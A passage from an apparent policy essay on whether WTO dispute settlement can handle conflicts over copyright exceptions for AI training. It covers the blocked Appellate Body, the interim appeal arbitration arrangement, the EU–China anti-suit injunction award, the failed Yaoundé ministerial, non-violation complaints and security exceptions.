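Retaliation could also widen the gap between national copyright rules. A country that won a dispute against the United States and got permission to suspend American copyrights could let its developers train on American books and films for free, which would be easy to do and popular with its technology industry. Arbitrators would have to put a yearly value on that copying. Even if the country restored the copyrights when the dispute ended, its developers would keep the models they had trained on those works.

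## Can the WTO still make and enforce rules?

Antigua and Brazil could threaten the United States with retaliation because the WTO had adopted final rulings in their favour. Since December 2019, a government that loses before a panel has usually been able to block adoption of the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has too few members to hear appeals.

### How an appeal blocks a ruling

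The Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. WTO governments chose them by consensus, so any one government could veto an appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked several of his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal, and the third left a year later.

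The United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its ninety-day deadlines, treated its own earlier rulings as precedent, and imposed obligations that governments had never accepted, especially on anti-dumping duties. Other governments conceded some of this and offered to write limits into the procedure, but the United States did not accept. President Biden kept the block in place. In June 2022 ministers promised a working dispute settlement system by 2024, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, but they missed the target. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay inoperative for years.

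WTO members normally adopt a panel report within sixty days, but if either side appeals, they have to wait until the appeal is finished, which now means indefinitely. The loser can therefore block adoption by appealing, even without good grounds, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States did this in 2020, after China won its case against the Section 301 tariffs.

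Even governments that defend the WTO system appeal panel reports to its Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed a panel report on EU duties on Indonesian steel, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

Under a law it passed in 2021, the EU can retaliate if it wins before a panel and the other side refuses arbitration and appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. If a panel ruled against American fair use for AI training and the United States blocked the case this way, the EU could act without the WTO's permission. That would be awkward because the EU once challenged Section 301 for allowing unilateral penalties, although it would have a panel report to support its retaliation.

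### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets two governments settle a case by arbitration. Participants promise in advance to send any appeal between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, who aim to finish in ninety days. The award binds both sides without adoption by the other members, so the loser cannot block it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, as in other WTO disputes.

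The arrangement covered 58 members and 59.5% of world trade when Vietnam joined in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Cambodia has since decided to join. In March, ministers from the EU, China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Malaysia, among others, signed Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). The United States, India, South Korea, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign.

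The outcome of a WTO case over copyright rules on AI training therefore depends heavily on which governments are involved. If the EU challenged Japan's Article 30-4, the two governments would get a final ruling. If the EU challenged American fair use or a future Indian compulsory licence, the defendant could block a ruling against it. Japan could block a ruling in favour of the United States in the same way.

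Governments have used the arrangement less than its membership suggests. Pelc finds in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that they join mainly to be able to bring challenges, yet arbitrators had heard only two appeals of this kind before 2025. One was about Turkish rules on medicines and took place under a separate agreement between Türkiye and the EU. The other was about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. The European Commission says Colombia has since revoked those duties.

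### The EU's case against Chinese court orders

The third appeal was the first about intellectual property. It began with standard-essential patents, which any phone maker must use to follow a technical standard such as 4G. The patents' owners promise to license them on fair terms, but owners and phone makers often disagree about the price.

In June 2020 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi asked a court in Wuhan to set the terms for patents owned by InterDigital, an American company. InterDigital went to court in Delhi to stop Xiaomi from using them. In September the Wuhan court ordered InterDigital to withdraw or suspend its Indian request and not to seek similar orders elsewhere, with a penalty of one million yuan (about $140,000) for each day it disobeyed. Lawyers call such an order an anti-suit injunction. Chinese courts issued four others that year, one of them against the Swedish company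 Ericsson.

In February 2022, the EU complained to the WTO that the five orders reflected an unwritten policy that breached TRIPS. China replied that its courts had merely applied ordinary procedural law in a few separate cases.

The panel, chaired by former TRIPS negotiator Adrian Macey, agreed with the EU that the policy existed. But it found that TRIPS requires each member to protect patents in its own territory and does not stop a member's courts from affecting lawsuits abroad, according to *EU v China*, the law firm Dacheng's account of the case. The EU won only on transparency, because China had not published the Xiaomi decision or supplied information the EU had asked for.

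On appeal, the arbitrators reversed the main finding in July 2025. Article 1.1 of TRIPS obliges members to "give effect" to the agreement, and the arbitrators held that a member must do so "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection and enforcement" in other members' territories (quoted in van Engelen and Vade 2026, *WTO Arbitration*). They found that China had frustrated other countries' patent systems by making it too expensive for patent owners to sue abroad. They upheld the finding on the unpublished decision.

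The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, rejects this reading in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026). It argues that Article 1.1 concerns only what members do at home, that Germany had made its courts available as TRIPS requires, and that China's orders bound companies, not the German state. The Japanese lawyer 宮岡 (2025), in *中国の禁訴令に関するパネル報告及び仲裁判断*, does not find it illogical to infer a duty not to actively obstruct other members. The arbitrators' view seems reasonable for orders as aggressive as these, since a right to sue in Delhi is worth little if using it costs $140,000 a day. It is much less clear how indirect obstruction can be and still count as a breach.

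China had ninety days to comply (Rouse, *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge*, 2025). After about two months, its Supreme People's Court issued a notice withdrawing the anti-suit injunction policy "to the extent that it ever existed" (ip fray, *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'*, 2026). The EU called the withdrawal a victory and promised to keep watching, because the end of an unwritten policy is hard to confirm (EU Reporter, *China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit injunction policy*, 2026).

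In April 2026, a specialist on Chinese patent law could not find the notice through ordinary searches of the court's websites. In China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), the same specialist reported knowing of no new Chinese injunctions of this kind since the ruling, but found court publications that still celebrated the old ones.

The arrangement did what its founders wanted. China lost an appeal, could not block the result and changed its position within the deadline. But it gave up little. All five orders dated from 2020, Chinese courts had become more cautious well before the award, and the Supreme People's Court could withdraw the policy by itself. Japan, by contrast, would need a new statute to narrow its copyright exception. The process was also slow. The appeal took about three months, but the award came 41 months after the EU's complaint.

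The EU has brought a second case, over Chinese courts that set worldwide licence prices without both sides' consent. The WTO set up a panel in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* (2026).

According to Conflict of Laws, a blog about cross-border litigation, the first award could also have "profound and arguably unprecedented effects" on international copyright cases. If a Japanese court ordered French authors not to sue a Japanese AI developer in Paris, the award would be a strong precedent against that order. But Japan's exception governs only copying in Japan and leaves French authors free to sue over copying in France. To challenge the exception, a complainant would have to argue that a country frustrates foreign copyright merely by letting developers train there. Accepting that argument would come close to making every country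 apply the strictest law.

Japan might also use the argument against the EU if the EU adopted the European Parliament's plan to make developers liable for training abroad. Japan might say that the EU was frustrating the balance struck in Japanese copyright law. Both Japan and the EU belong to the arrangement, so Japan could take the case to a final ruling. However, the arbitrators protected owners' ability to enforce their rights, and Japan would be asking them to protect an exception to those rights.

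### Yaoundé and the rules that governments could not agree on

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. They agreed to continue negotiations on fishing subsidies and approved some help for small and developing economies. They did not agree on a general declaration, a programme for reforming the WTO, or either of two long-standing moratoriums that were due to expire.

Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, which probably include downloaded books and streamed films. The United States wanted to make the agreement permanent. Several developing countries wanted to remain free to tax digital imports, and Brazil argued for a short extension because AI and 3D printing were changing trade so quickly (Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*). A draft offered extensions of four to six years, but the talks ran out of time. Ministers had made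 the reform programme depend on a deal about duties, so the programme failed too, according to the research institute IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

Linking issues in negotiations helped produce TRIPS, but in Yaoundé it let one disagreement block several other decisions. Every holdout is now a WTO member and can refuse a new deal without losing what it already has.

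One member's refusal can keep an agreement out of the WTO's rulebook. India blocked an agreement on making foreign investment easier that had 129 supporters, even after Türkiye dropped its objection during the meeting.

A smaller group of 66 members, including the EU, China, Japan and Singapore, made more progress on digital trade by deciding to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves. Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, notes that they account for about 70% of world trade and considers the agreement possibly the conference's most significant result. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants and was to take effect once 45 of them had accepted it. Brazil and India stayed out, as did the United States, reportedly to keep its freedom to regulate.

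The agreement does not regulate AI training, but it is the most plausible model for an agreement that does. Its participants include the EU, Japan and Singapore, which already let developers copy works for data analysis. The participants could agree on a shared technical format for opt-outs without waiting for all 166 WTO members. But the group, which started work in 2017, needed more than eight years to get this far on easier subjects. The agreement is also outside the WTO's rulebook, so a participant cannot take a breach to an ordinary WTO panel or ask for cross-retaliation.

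Some countries outside the agreement object even to this arrangement. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended it (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). In October the United States said the Director-General had no authority to keep the official record of acceptances for a group of 67, and the EU said she did (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026)).

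Ministers had sent the unfinished decisions back to the General Council, where ambassadors run the WTO between conferences. Its October meeting also ended without concrete decisions (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Peter Ungphakorn of Trade β Blog reviewed the autumn's negotiations in *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) and found no real progress on substance in any of them. He blames governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs. A proposal on AI training would have to compete for attention with these issues, and with fishing subsidies and farm trade inside the WTO.

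### Complaints against laws that break no rule

The second moratorium that lapsed in Yaoundé concerned non-violation complaints, in which one government accuses another of undermining benefits it could fairly expect from a treaty, without claiming that the other broke it. The idea comes from trade in goods. In 1950 Chile successfully complained that Australia had stopped subsidising a fertiliser imported from Chile but still subsidised a competing one. Australia had broken no rule, but it had reduced the value of a tariff promise to Chile.

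The complainant must identify a government measure, show that the treaty entitled the complainant to expect some benefit, and prove that the measure reduced that benefit. It must also show that it could not have "reasonably anticipated" the measure when the parties made their deal. In 1998 the United States lost a case over Kodak's film sales in Japan, partly because it should have foreseen some of the measures it complained about. If the complainant wins, the other government must offer a satisfactory adjustment, usually compensation, but need not repeal its law.

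Article 64 of TRIPS suspended these complaints for five years, until 2000, and asked the TRIPS Council to examine their "scope and modalities", meaning which cases they could cover and how they would work. The Council never agreed on a recommendation. From 2001, ministers repeatedly promised not to file any until their next conference. In Yaoundé, some developing countries wanted this moratorium and the one on customs duties extended for the same length of time. When the talks on customs duties failed, both expired.

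The United States and Switzerland have long argued that non-violation and situation complaints become available under TRIPS once the moratorium on them ends, and that panels can work out the details case by case. American officials at a December 2025 meeting, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026), called the availability of such claims the rule in WTO law and the TRIPS moratorium an exception.

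Developing countries answer that TRIPS sets minimum standards and does not guarantee sales, so no one can say what benefit a member was supposed to receive. They worry most about medicines. Colombia gave the example of an unnamed rich country that had cut the monthly cost of insulin from $400 to $35 by controlling its price. A foreign government that imposed such controls could respect every patent and still be accused of making patents less valuable. The EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea have also opposed these complaints under TRIPS, so the dispute is not simply between rich and poor countries.

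The South Centre argues in *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) that non-violation and situation complaints under TRIPS are still unavailable. Article 64 requires ministers to agree by consensus on their scope and modalities, and they have not done so. The moratorium's lapse ended a political promise not to file, but in the South Centre's view it could not create a right to file. The paper adds that most members have held this view for decades.

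The wording of Article 64 favours the American view. It suspended the complaints for a fixed period and required a consensus to extend the suspension, which would have been unnecessary if the complaints could not start without a consensus. Members have repeatedly renewed their promise not to bring these complaints, but that fits either view, since governments also renew a promise when they fear what would happen without it.

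Daniel Gervais, a law professor who has followed the issue since the Uruguay Round, thinks members may now file non-violation complaints but would find them very hard to win (*The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, 2026). He expects governments to use the possibility mostly as a threat in bilateral talks. The lapse may also have effects beyond the WTO, because some free trade agreements tie their own intellectual property chapters to the moratorium, according to the campaign group Third World Network.

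The South Centre worries that a panel could accept a complaint and nobody could correct the ruling on appeal, but this risk is smaller than it sounds. If the United States won such a case against India, India could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and the ruling would have no legal force. Members of the interim appeal arrangement could have arbitrators review a ruling in a case between them.

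### Whether AI training exceptions are exposed

A week before Yaoundé, Kilic (2026) warned in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* that the lapse would expose the copyright exceptions that AI developers depend on. A foreign government could complain that fair use deprives its authors of income they expected from TRIPS, even if fair use passes the three-step test. Kilic therefore thought Washington was working against its own AI industry by letting the moratorium lapse.

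The United States and Switzerland say that WTO members cannot bring non-violation complaints against measures that a TRIPS exception covers. If a panel agreed, such complaints would add little, because an exception that failed the three-step test would already breach TRIPS and one that passed would be safe. No panel has yet confirmed this position, so a US government defending fair use would need a panel to accept it.

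This protection has one gap. A country that won with Senftleben's argument that copies for data mining are not reproductions would have broken no rule, but it would not be relying on an exception either. The complainant could then say that it had expected the reproduction right to cover commercial companies copying entire libraries, whatever the technology.

The "reasonably anticipated" test would matter a great deal in such a case. American fair use has been in the statute since 1976, so every government that signed TRIPS knew about it, though none could have foreseen that developers would use it to copy billions of pages. Negotiators in the early 1990s could not have predicted Japan's Article 30-4, passed in 2018, but they could have predicted that countries would write new exceptions for new technology, as governments confirmed in the WIPO treaty of 1996. A panel would also have to value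 the lost benefit, using the same kind of doubtful figures that made the music case difficult.

Gervais thinks a complaint is more likely to focus on enforcement than on copyright exceptions. A complainant might accept that a country's copyright law meets TRIPS standards but argue that authors there have no practical way to learn whether a developer copied their books. This claim would be new and hard to win, but it fits the evidence better than a challenge to fair use, since authors' lack of information about training data is well documented.

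The IELP Blog post argues that any complaint is unlikely. The United States, the main supporter of non-violation claims, has not filed a WTO complaint of any kind since 2019. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has spoken favourably of non-violation claims, but Section 301 gives him a faster way to punish the same conduct.

### Security exceptions

Governments increasingly describe advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the WTO agreements have a national security exception. Article XXI of the agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or trade in arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article 73 of TRIPS repeats these terms.

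The United States maintains that each state judges for itself whether it meets the conditions of the WTO's security exception, and that a panel can only note that a government has invoked the exception. The words "which it considers" partly support this. But there would have been little point in listing the situations in which the exception applies if a government could also decide whether there was an emergency.

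A panel rejected the American view in 2019, in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, defining one as armed conflict, the threat of it, or severe tension or instability in or around a state. It let Russia define its own security interests, provided it did so in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency.

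In 2020 another panel applied this test to TRIPS. Saudi Arabia had cut all relations with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate service called beoutQ was broadcasting the sports channels of Qatar's beIN to Saudi viewers. The panel found a plausible connection between the emergency and preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because the Saudi government wanted no dealings with Qataris. It found no such connection for the failure to prosecute beoutQ, whose piracy also harmed football leagues and other rights holders outside Qatar.

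| Measure | Emergency in international relations? | Plausible link to security? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian limits on Ukrainian transit, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Russia won and nobody appealed |
| Saudi measures that kept beIN from hiring lawyers, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Saudi Arabia won this point |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ, 2020 | Yes | No | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void |
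| American steel and aluminium tariffs, 2022 | No | Not decided | The United States appealed into the void |

The panels left governments a lot of freedom once an emergency exists, but they did not accept that economic rivalry creates one. The exception therefore fits some AI measures better than others. American limits on chip exports to China fit best, partly because a government can also rely on the clause on military supplies. China complained about them to the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions.

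Trager and colleagues propose banning imports of AI services from countries without safety inspections. Such a ban would be harder to defend as a security measure, because the fear that a laboratory will lose control of a model is not a crisis between states, at least until something goes badly wrong. The WTO's security articles also protect action taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so the governments behind the ban could seek a UN Security Council resolution, but the United States or China could veto it.

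The United States could also defend its copyright rules at the WTO on security grounds. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that fair use for AI training was a matter of national security. If the United States lost the copyright argument in a WTO case and fell back on this one, a panel following the Saudi ruling would ask what emergency the country faced and how letting AI companies train on novels for free helped to meet it. The United States would probably lose, but it could then block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

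A safety treaty modelled on TRIPS would face a bigger difficulty. Article 73 lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, even outside an emergency. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, the United States could refuse to report an incident at any of these companies, and China could do the same for its own developers.

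The Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, has a better clause to copy. A government cannot keep inspectors out of a suspected site just by calling it secret. The government can cover equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show them that it is complying.
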